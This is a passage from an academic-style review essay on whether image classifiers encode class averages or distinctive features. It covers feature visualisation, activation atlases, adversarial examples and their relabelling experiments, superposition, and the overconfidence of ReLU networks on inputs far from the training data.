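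If most training photographs of mortarboards show a wearer's face, the network has ignored a typical feature of the class that doesn't help distinguish it from gowns. That would favour the distinctive-feature view, but Tagade and Rumbelow don't report how common such faces are. Their other prediction, that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people, had weaker support. The accuracies were 72.5% and 60%, and with about 50 photographs in each group, that gap could easily be chance.

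These images can also show that a network doesn't need the supposed object to produce its output. Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes images made to get the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" from a captioning network. They contained branches but no birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the caption still mentioned one. The photograph test makes this convincing because it rules out the possibility that the bird was missing only by accident of the drawing procedure.

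### Several pictures for one class

If one class output responds to both red and green peppers, a single picture made to excite it may mix them or show only one kind. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues tried to show the different kinds separately. They took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and recorded each image's 4,096 activations in a layer near the end of the network. They then reduced these activations to two dimensions and divided the images into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the pixels of the 15 images nearest its centre and used this average, instead of noise, as the starting picture for feature visualisation.

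The results varied widely. "Bell pepper" gave red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. "Movie theater" gave rows of seats as well as exteriors by day and night, and "bow tie" gave ties on people and on cats. One image made for "grocery store" scored higher for "custard apple", because some photographs in the "grocery store" class show produce.

Nguyen and colleagues take the more complete objects as support for the idea that classifiers encode typical examples as well as a few discriminative features. But much of the typical content was already in the starting pictures. The researchers clustered real photographs, averaged 15 from each cluster and then used the network to sharpen the result. They chose 15 because averages of 1, 50, 100 or 200 worked less well. Random starting images tend to lead to pictures that resemble one another. The experiment shows that one output can respond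 to very different scenes, which counts against a single average picture, but it doesn't show that the network stores ten average pictures of its own.

Olah and colleagues produced varied images without starting from photographs. They optimised several images for the same unit at once and rewarded differences in their textures, measured with Gram matrices. For one hidden unit, the ordinary procedure produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. One of the photographs that excited the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

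The unit needed only a texture, but the first picture seemed to show a typical part of a dog and would have supported the wrong account. The method's reward for variety, though, can introduce unrelated details. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, a mixture that fits neither an average animal nor one obvious visual feature.

### Parts that combine into objects

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how a later layer combines such units into a car detector in Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The detector receives input from units for windows, wheels and car bodies, and its weights favour windows near the top and wheels near the bottom. A picture with the wheels above the windows should excite it less, so this unit uses the arrangement of parts as well as their presence.

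*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps a larger set of features in the same network. The researchers passed a million training images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a map so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into cells, and made an image from the average activation in each cell.

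Their procedure comes closer to picturing an average than maximising a logit does. With v for a cell's average and h for the activations that the new image produces, they maximised

(h·v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ

The first factor increases with the strength of the activations along v, and the second with how closely their proportions match those of v. An image that exaggerates one feature at the expense of the others therefore scores lower on the second factor, but exaggerating every feature equally doesn't reduce it.

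The cells that contributed most to "fireboat" in one of the later middle layers showed windows, cranes and water. The windows alone were stronger evidence for "streetcar", but water in place of buildings made the two classes easy to separate. The atlas also suggested a way to fool the network. Adding a picture of a baseball, which an average shark photograph is unlikely to contain, can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

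The final layer could still compare an image's window, crane and water features with the average features of fireboat images. The part detectors are evidence only against the idea that the network compares a whole photograph with a whole stored picture in one step.

### How constraints can supply the cat

More natural pictures aren't necessarily more faithful to the network. Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes feature visualisation as a search that combines a classifier with a model of realistic images. By Bayes' rule,

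log p(x | cat) = log p(cat | x) + log p(x) − log p(cat)

The first term on the right comes from the classifier, and the second measures how realistic the image x is. Suppose a classifier detects only pointed ears, and only cats have pointed ears in the training photographs. Combined with a perfect model of photographs, it would produce whole cats, because realistic pictures with such ears contain the rest of the animal. A classifier that compared images with an average whole cat could produce the same pictures. In both cases, the legs and tail would come from the realism model.

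Weaker constraints also affect what the pictures seem to show. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues got fewer scattered fragments by first making a blurry object and then updating the centre of the image more than its edges. This often produced a single object in the middle, as in many training photographs, but the researchers had built that placement into their method.

The constraints don't determine everything in a visualisation. In another test from the survey, the researchers trained a classifier on images with swapped colour channels and visualised it with a generator trained on ordinary photographs. The pictures came out in the swapped colours, which is good evidence that a visualisation can carry information from the classifier. But it is much harder to check whether the classifier needed a cat's legs than to check colour.

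### Comparing activations with those of real photographs

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes these pictures the way it processes photographs. They randomly chose ten ImageNet classes, used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten visualisations of each, and recorded the activations throughout Inception-V1. At each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. On their scale, 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different classes.

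In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a picture made to maximise the cat logit produced activations no more similar to those of a cat photograph than a photograph of a plane or a pizza did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

To check whether any unusual image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class from these collections were still more similar to one another than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary differences between collections therefore can't explain the result.

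The test may be too strict because it compares activations position by position, with 802,816 values in the largest layer. A picture with several cat heads scattered across it could activate the right kinds of unit in the wrong places and score badly. But the position of the cat also varies between photographs, and the visualisations still scored much worse. They seem to produce a high cat logit through different activations from those that real cats produce, which would make them poor guides to how the network recognises cats in photographs.

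Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the routes for photographs and visualisations can be completely separate. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 with a detector that distinguished photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. For a photograph, the circuit passed on the original output, such as the score for feathers. For a visualisation, it passed on a different one, such as the score for doughnuts. Visualising the feather output would therefore produce a doughnut. They could also make outputs show the *Mona Lisa*. When they scrambled the visualisations for the whole final layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

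A second trick needed no detector. The researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero until activations exceed the range produced by photographs. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer then became nearly identical, and accuracy didn't change. The trick works because the visualisation procedure usually pushes activations far beyond that range, while a class mean lies well inside it. The gap is smaller in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Nobody suggests that ordinary training builds such circuits.

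### Can a generated image be closer to the average than a photograph?

Tagade and Rumbelow replied that better constraints solve the problem. They penalised fine-grained noise, changed the pixels directly instead of through a frequency representation, and applied stronger random shifts, rotations and rescaling. They call the resulting images prototypes and compared their activations with the mean activations of 100 photographs from the same class. The table shows rank correlations with that mean, averaged over all layers and 11 classes.

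| | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The generated images were slightly closer to the class mean than real photographs were. Images made with the older method had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.33 for three example classes, so the new constraints made a clear difference. Tagade and Rumbelow used this same measure to choose among 125 settings for the random movements, which favours their method, although they did so on goldfish, which was not one of the 11 test classes.

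But beating a single photograph is easier than it sounds. One can write a photograph's activations in a layer as

g + m + e

where g is the part that photographs of all classes share, m is what the class adds, and e is the photograph's individual variation, such as a cat's pose, the lighting and the background. Averaged over many photographs of the class, e nearly disappears, so the class mean is about g + m. Any image with less individual variation than a photograph will tend to lie closer to this mean.

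The size of the effect can be estimated by treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones and the three parts as uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.50 between a photograph and its class mean implies that e has three times the variance of g + m. Averaging the activations of just two photographs would halve the variance of e and raise the correlation to

1/√(1 + 3/2) ≈ 0.63

This is well above the 0.54 of the generated prototypes.

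The image might not need many class features to reach a correlation of 0.54 with the class mean. In ResNet-18, photographs of other classes already have a correlation of 0.41 with that mean, so the shared part g accounts for about 0.41/0.50, or 82%, of its variance. On the same assumptions, an image with g, half the usual individual variation and nothing specific to the class would also reach 0.54. The generated images do contain class features, since they have high logits, and classes differ more in the last layers than these overall averages suggest. But the comparison can't show that the generated images depict the network's average member of the class. A fairer test would remove g first and compare the generated images with averages of a few photographs.

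Geirhos and colleagues compared visualisations with individual photographs, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow compared theirs with a mean. Tagade and Rumbelow make a good case that the older visualisations were unnatural partly because of avoidable choices. But they give no reason to think that a logit peaks at the class mean, and they don't show which of the pictured features the network needs.

### What people can predict from the pictures

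A useful picture of what excites a unit should help people predict how the unit will respond to changes in a photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with hidden units from nine layers of Inception-V1. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch lowered the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

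Before choosing, participants saw either nine reference images for the unit or none. The references were visualisations, photographs that strongly excited the unit, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Each condition had 50 crowd workers, and two of the researchers also did the task as experts.

| Reference images | Crowd workers, % correct | Experts, % correct |
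|---|---|---|
| Visualisations | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Both | 67 | 68 |
| Blurred photographs | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for visualisations, but the difference doesn't matter here. Visualisations helped a little, and ordinary photographs helped just as much. Even just choosing the copy with the main object less covered was right 63% of the time, without any knowledge of the unit.

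Supporters of feature visualisation hoped it would separate what excites a unit from what appears alongside it, for example a dog's eye from the rest of its face. If the visualisations did this well, participants who saw them should have done better than those who saw photographs, in which eyes and faces nearly always appear together. The patches may have been too coarse to reveal this advantage, since each covered about 16% of the image and could hide an eye along with much of the face.

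Zimmermann and colleagues tested hidden units rather than class outputs, and people already know what the "cat" output is for. A similar test for a class would show people a visualisation of "cat" and ask which lowers the cat logit more, covering the ears or covering an equally large area of fur.

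## What adversarial examples show about averages and features

Unlike covering a cat's ears, an adversarial change to a photograph is too small for people to notice, yet it changes the classifier's answer. A classifier that only compares images with class averages can fail in this way, even though the altered photograph looks as much like the average cat as the original did. Adversarial examples therefore don't rule out that a classifier is comparing images with averages.

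### A fragile nearest-mean classifier

Suppose two classes of images are the size of CIFAR-10's, with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and their average images differ by 0.02 at every value. Each value varies independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 0.25. The nearest-mean rule would be wrong 48% of the time if it used only one pixel value.

When the rule uses all 3,072 values, the variation mostly cancels out and the differences add up. The distance between the two averages is 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.11. The rule misclassifies an image only when variation moves the image more than half that distance towards the other average. Half the distance is 2.2 standard deviations, so the error rate is about 1.3%.

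Moving every value slightly more than 0.01 towards the other class's average takes the image past the halfway point, so even the class's own average image gets the wrong label. This change is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically move an image only 1/55 as far along the line between the averages, which is why ordinary noise has so little effect.

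Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for linear classifiers in general. If η is the change to image x and w is the weights, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

When no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging change shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. More pixels therefore allow a larger shift in the score without a larger change to any pixel. In one test, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after changes of 0.25 per pixel. People can still read the digits after such a large change because nearly all the pixels are black or white.

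The nearest-mean rule makes more mistakes on real photographs than in the two-class example, because neighbouring pixels vary together and so their variation cancels less well. But it is no harder to fool, because the change needed to move one class's average past the halfway point to the other doesn't depend on how the images vary around it.

Goodfellow and colleagues also thought that deep networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly. This is disputed, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. The nearest-mean rule is exactly linear, so the example holds whichever side is right about deep networks.

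A classifier's confidence in its wrong answers is more informative than the answers themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues compared two classifiers on altered digits. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose score falls with distance from a stored centre, got 55.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. An RBF network can pick the wrong class, but its score drops because the altered image is far from every centre.

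Confident mistakes are therefore evidence against the claim that a class's score falls as an image moves away from the class average, but not against the nearest-mean rule, because its linear form can also give one class a large lead on images far from both averages. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks that resist attack as RBF networks do, but every version that resisted also fitted its training images badly.

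### Learning from wrongly labelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether these small changes carry real information about the classes. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With y = +1 for one class and −1 for the other,

usefulness of f = average of y·f(x)

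robust usefulness of f = average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can remove or reverse its relation to the label. In the two-class example, the nearest-mean score has a usefulness of 0.91. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε, its robust usefulness is about

0.91 − 91·ε

which falls below zero once ε passes 0.01. The difference between two class averages can thus be a non-robust feature itself, so finding non-robust features in a network doesn't rule out averages.

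Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found something similar in real photographs of trucks and frogs. He split the images into separate directions of variation and found none that was both useful and fragile, but adding up many weak, fragile directions produced one that was.

Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
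2. Choose a wrong "target" class for each training image and adjust the pixels slightly until the network gives that answer.
3. Relabel the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

The total length of each change was at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value. To a person, nearly every image in the new training set looks mislabeled. In one version, the researchers chose the targets at random. In the other, the target for each class was always the next class in the list, so all the birds were labeled "cat" and all the ships were labeled "truck".

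The new networks labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly after training with random targets and 43.7% after training with fixed targets. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original images got 95.3%. On a nine-group version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, but these are harder to interpret because more than half of the original classes in it are dogs.

The result with random targets is weak evidence about whether classifiers learn averages. Each label covers nearly the same mixture of photographs, so the average pictures for "ship" and "frog" differ almost entirely because of the added changes. If the changes towards "ship" make images slightly bluer, a nearest-mean rule could learn from that too. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the same images using only features that small changes can't reverse. It reached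 23.5% accuracy, so visible properties such as colour explain part of the result. He compares this with a total of 88%, but the matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. With fixed targets, his classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

Fixed targets are a much better test of the picture claim, that a network stores an average picture of each class. The pictures labelled "truck" are now slightly altered ships, so their average lies within 0.5 of the average ship, while the pictures labelled "ship" are altered horses. A classifier that used average pictures would therefore not label the average ship a "ship" unless the average horse were within 1 of it, or about 0.018 per pixel value. The two averages are presumably further apart than that, because ship photographs are much bluer than horse photographs.

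The size of the changes matters. In the two-class example, changing every value by 0.02 would make each class's average equal to the other's, and a nearest-mean rule trained on the relabelled images would learn the true classes.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that the new networks gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label, such as "truck" for a ship, for 16.2%. Information that people can't see had influenced the networks more than the visible objects had. As a control, the researchers made the changes with a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because such a network shouldn't depend on non-robust features. Networks trained on those images mostly learned the shifted labels.

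The experiment is good evidence that classifiers learn distinctive features that people can't see, rather than an average picture of each class. It doesn't rule out averages in feature space, because the last layer could still compare how strongly these features appear in an image with their average strength in each class.

### Changes that don't teach a new network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that some adversarial examples contain no such information. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that images made to fool one network also fool others. Nakkiran suppressed transfer by adjusting each image so that one ResNet-18 gave the target answer while ten others kept giving the correct one. When the change to each pixel was limited, images made with the standard method led a newly trained network to give the target answer 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's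 images did so 0.8% of the time, although they fooled the original network 98.6% of the time.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The table shows the percentage of ordinary test images to which the new network gave the true label or the shifted label. "Total" and "per pixel" indicate whether the limit applied to the total change or to the change in each pixel.

| Images used for training | True label | Shifted label |
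|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues: ordinary network, total | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Ilyas and colleagues: attack-resistant network, total | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| Nakkiran: standard method, total | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran: standard method, per pixel | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran: changes that don't transfer, total | 2.8 | 70.8 |
| Nakkiran: changes that don't transfer, per pixel | 2.5 | 75.9 |

New networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost nothing from the changes and classified by what people see. When he used the standard method, the new networks still predicted the true labels more often than chance, but with the per-pixel limit the new network predicted the shifted label more often than the true one. He used a smaller network and different limits from the first experiment, so the finding there that the network relied more on information people can't see isn't a general rule.

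In a second example, Nakkiran made images that were all white or all black, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by nearly 0.9. A nearest-mean rule would do the same, since the class averages are light and dark squares. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network resisted attack.

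A class average can't explain that failure. To fit a white square labelled "black", the network has to treat it differently from nearly identical white squares, so some very small changes to the image must change its answer. One would expect this fragility from a network that memorises examples. It may matter less for ordinary photographs, where fewer labels are wrong.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. So they argued that removing flaws such as overfitting would not be enough to make networks robust. They also took Nakkiran's main result as support, because if examples transfer when networks learn the same non-robust features, a new network shouldn't learn anything from changes that don't transfer. The reply is convincing that such features exist, but it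 doesn't establish how many of a network's mistakes they cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was copying the first one, as in knowledge distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it couldn't be copying weights, since the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. They said that copying features would fit their own proposal, and that those features must be useful on ordinary images, or the new network would fail on them.

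### Features that share directions

Ilyas and colleagues' account concerns which patterns in the images are useful. A newer one concerns how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent 100 features in it if the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. With aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, scaled to length one, the strength that later layers read for feature j is

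aⱼ + the sum, over all other features i, of aᵢ·(vᵢ·vⱼ)

Few features are active in an ordinary image, so their overlaps with any other feature add up to little. An attacker can slightly activate many features at once. If 200 features each overlap feature j by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.05 adds 1 to the reading for j, even though the pattern that j detects is absent.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected this to adversarial examples in small artificial networks but left open how far it explains attacks in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link in both directions, using small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers, then reconstructed the features. Making each feature rarer led the networks to pack in more features, which also made them easier to attack. Adversarial training, which trains a network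 on images altered to fool it, reduced the packing.

They couldn't control superposition in a real classifier, so they tested only the second direction there. They trained sparse autoencoders on several ResNet-18s, to re-express a layer's activations using a few features from a long list. The activations of adversarially trained networks were easier to reconstruct, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that varied in fewer ways might also be easier to reconstruct. In another test, a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, which is what we would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once.

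Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. (The two-class pixel example is vulnerable without it.) For a simple linear network, they prove which small change most effectively raises the score of class k relative to class j. With W for the weights of the first layer and w for the class weights of the last layer, it is proportional to

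Wᵀ·(w_k − w_j)

The changes that attacks found in practice matched this direction closely, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97.

In a collapsed network, w_k − w_j is also the direction from the mean of class j to the mean of class k, so the best attack is the same whether we describe the last layer as comparing averages or as weighing distinctive features. Class means can also share directions. Evenly spacing the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 999 dimensions, but a ResNet-18 has only 512 features.

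Gorton and Lewis think superposition explains the relabelling experiment too, because the altered images activate mixtures of features that are useful on ordinary images. The two accounts may therefore be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine them using small networks and 100 artificial features, 70 of which he designated non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70. But he had made the other 30 features 30 times stronger, so dropping the weak ones did little harm, and the attacks could easily overwhelm them. The result shows that the combined account is coherent, but not that it describes image classifiers.

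### Large changes that networks ignore

Networks can also make the opposite mistake and give the same answer after a change that people would consider decisive. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) report that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy penalty. This explanation fits the idea that training rewards a network less and less for learning further features.

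A network can ignore large changes to an image and still use averages. With two classes, the nearest-mean rule on pixels responds only to changes along the direction between the two class averages, which is one direction out of 3,072. Any change at right angles to that direction leaves the answer the same, however large it is. With ten classes, at most nine directions matter.

The evidence is stronger against the distance claim, at least when distance is measured between pictures. A large change to an image will usually change its distance from an average picture, even if the same average remains the closest. If that distance changes but the network's activations stay the same, its scores can't reflect the distance. They could still reflect distance in feature space, where the original and changed images are at the same point.

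Ilyas and colleagues made pairs of this kind for another purpose. They started with one training photograph and adjusted its pixels until its feature vector came close to that of a second, unrelated photograph. For an ordinary network, the result still looked more like the first photograph. It can be described as a case of oversensitivity, because a modest change to the first photograph moved the feature vector a long way, or of excessive invariance, because the result looks completely different from the second photograph but has nearly the same feature vector.

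Feather and colleagues (2023) study such matched images, which they call "model metamers". In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. Model metamers are different images that produce the same activations at some layer of a network.

These pairs limit what one can infer from tight clusters. If a picture that looks like a truck has the same feature vector as a cat photograph, the two are equally close to the cat mean. The class mean describes the training cats well, but many images that look nothing like cats may lie at the same point.

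Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained to resist small changes were more likely to ignore changes that altered an image's true class. Adversarial training rewards a network for giving the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of a training photograph. If some of those images really belong to another class, the network learns to mislabel them.

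### Images from adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful allowed change to each training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on the changed image. With θ for the weights, it minimises

average over training images of [the highest penalty(θ, x + δ) over all allowed changes δ]

Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 90.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a ResNet-50 with standard training. When attacks changed the images by a total length of 0.25, the adversarially trained network labelled 82.5% correctly, while the standard network labelled 4.5% correctly.

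Adversarially trained networks also produce more recognisable pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that adversarial training made a network's first-layer weights more localised and easier to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues cite a similar observation by Tsipras and colleagues (2018) about gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the penalty. The gradients often look like noise in ordinary networks, but tend to follow things that people recognise in adversarially trained ones. Santurkar and colleagues (2019) synthesised images with a single adversarially trained classifier.

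Do such pictures show that the network has learned prototypes? Ilyas and colleagues' mathematical model gives the average view some support. Two normally distributed classes have opposite means and the same covariance matrix Σ. Ordinary training learns the true means and covariance, and classifies with Fisher's discriminant, whose weights are Σ⁻¹ times the mean. Adversarial training learns the same means. For small enough attacks, however, it replaces Σ with

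Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √((1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the allowed attack gets larger. A smaller λ adds more of the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. With the identity matrix alone, Fisher's discriminant would become the nearest-mean rule.

In the example of fur and ears, Fisher's weight on fur was −0.25 times its weight on ears, while the nearest-mean rule gave fur no weight. Putting λ = 1 into the formula changes the ratio to about −0.19. Adversarial training therefore moves this classifier towards the nearest-mean rule and makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. The classifier's gradient also moves closer to the line between the two averages, so the gradient would look more like a change from one class to the other. In more than two dimensions, Ilyas and colleagues prove this better alignment only for the worst-case means.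 Deep networks are also not linear classifiers on normally distributed pixels.

Even under the nearest-mean rule, the gradient points along the difference between the class averages. A recognisable gradient is therefore compatible with that rule, but it shows this difference rather than the average cat.

The distinctive-feature view would also predict these pictures. Adversarial training removes the reward for any feature that a small change can reverse. Reversing the remaining features takes larger changes to the image, which people are more likely to notice. These features needn't be typical of the class or even part of the object. The fingers around a tench are easy to see and hard to erase with a tiny change, so an adversarially trained network could still use them.

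Ilyas and colleagues also generated pictures by starting from random noise and adjusting it to match the feature vector of a training image. The results resembled the original images when they used an adversarially trained network, but not when they used an ordinary one. If the pictures resemble the particular photographs and not just their classes, the feature vectors must retain details such as a cat's pose and colour. A more direct way to look for a prototype would be to match the mean feature vector of all the cats instead of the vector of one photograph.

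## Whether the typical member gets the highest score

If a network scored images by their distance from a class average, the average cat would get the highest cat score, and any difference from it would lower the score. A linear score instead keeps rising past the average cat. To find out which pattern trained networks follow, researchers have tested them on exaggerated and meaningless images and compared their scores with people's judgements of typicality.

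### An exaggerated cat

In the fur-and-ears example, the average cat has 10 for fur and 3 for ears, and the average dog has 10 and 1. Fisher's weights give the log-odds of "cat" over "dog", which is the logarithm of how many times more probable "cat" is:

log-odds = −0.67·(fur − 10) + 2.67·(ears − 2)

The table applies this formula to four animals. Distances are in standard deviations and take into account that fur and ears vary together.

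| Animal | Fur | Ears | Distance from the cat mean | Log-odds of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with rounder ears | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Average cat | 10 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Hairless cat with average ears | 0 | 3 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Animal with enormous ears | 10 | 9 | 6.9 | 18.7 |

The odds of "cat" are about 14 to 1 for the average cat and about 130 million to 1 for the animal with enormous ears, although almost no cat looks like that. The hairless cat also has higher odds than the average one. In this example, animals with little fur usually have less pointed ears, so an ear score of 3 is stronger evidence of a cat when the fur is missing.

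None of these scores is a mistake. For equally common classes,

log-odds = log p(animal | cat) − log p(animal | dog)

The first term is highest for the average cat. It is 24 lower for the animal with enormous ears, which makes such an animal about 26 billion times rarer among cats. But the second term falls by 40, so the animal is rarer still among dogs, and the log-odds rise by 16. Training on labels rewards a network only for telling cats from dogs, not for judging how typical a cat is.

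The prototype models that Battleday and colleagues fitted to people's choices can have the same property, because the nearest-mean rule is linear too. A person who compared animals with an average cat and an average dog could also be most certain about the exaggerated cat. Only similarity to a single prototype peaks at the average, so choices between two categories are a poor test for that peak.

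### Near certainty about meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that would get the highest possible probability for some class. They altered images at random and kept an altered image whenever it beat the best one so far for any class. One version of the search changed pixels separately, while the other changed a small program that drew regular patterns.

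LeNet, trained on handwritten digits, soon gave 99.99% probability to images that look nothing like digits. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with images built from separate pixels. After 20,000 rounds, the median probability across the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, though images for 45 classes scored above 99%. With images made of regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, about as high as for real photographs.

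Many of these patterns contain something that distinguishes the class. The one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search had to produce only features that set a class apart, and could leave out its other typical features. When they erased some copies of a repeated element, the probability often fell a little, so the extra copies had raised the score.

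They also retrained AlexNet with an extra class for such images. New searches then reached a median score of only 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of program into the extra class. It had apparently learned what distinguishes the program's drawings from photographs, which is another distinctive feature, rather than how far an image lies from an average starfish. Retraining LeNet didn't help, even after 15 rounds.

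AlexNet and LeNet are old networks, and the results come from a search for their worst failures. The results are still strong evidence against the idea that these networks compared images with average pictures. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the networks used averages in feature space, because an image that looks meaningless can have nearly the same feature vector as a photograph.

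### Why confidence grows far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, must be confident about some inputs unlike anything in training. The proof covers most of the convolutional networks discussed so far.

Each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, passing its input through unchanged. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear function of the pixels. Now multiply all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α. There are only finitely many combinations of on and off, and the proof shows that the combination eventually stops changing. From then on, the logit of class k is

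logit_k(αx) = α·(v_k·x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The lead of the highest logit over each of the others grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. The exceptions are ties and networks in which two classes have exactly the same v.

In an RBF network, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of terms like exp(−γ·‖x − x_i‖²), where x_i is a training image. All these terms shrink to zero as x moves away from the training images. Hein and colleagues also prove that the logits then become equal, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

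The theorem guarantees only that some class wins, so it doesn't show that an exaggerated cat gets a higher cat score. Multiplying a cat photograph's pixels by a large number might make the winning class "truck". The theorem also doesn't apply directly to real images, because their pixel values have an upper limit. To see how much this limit matters, the researchers multiplied images of random noise until a network gave one class 99.9% probability. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then cut all values back to the allowed range, which left mostly white pixels in the images for the CIFAR-10 network. Both networks still gave one class a probability above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

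A network can classify well without this confidence. Hein and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network to give every class equal probability on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Its average top probability on noise was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, down from 82.5%. Its error rate on ordinary test images was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% before. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, which contains different classes, its average top probability stayed at 76.4%. The training had taught it to recognise noise but hadn't made its confidence fall with distance in general.

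### Caricatures of faces

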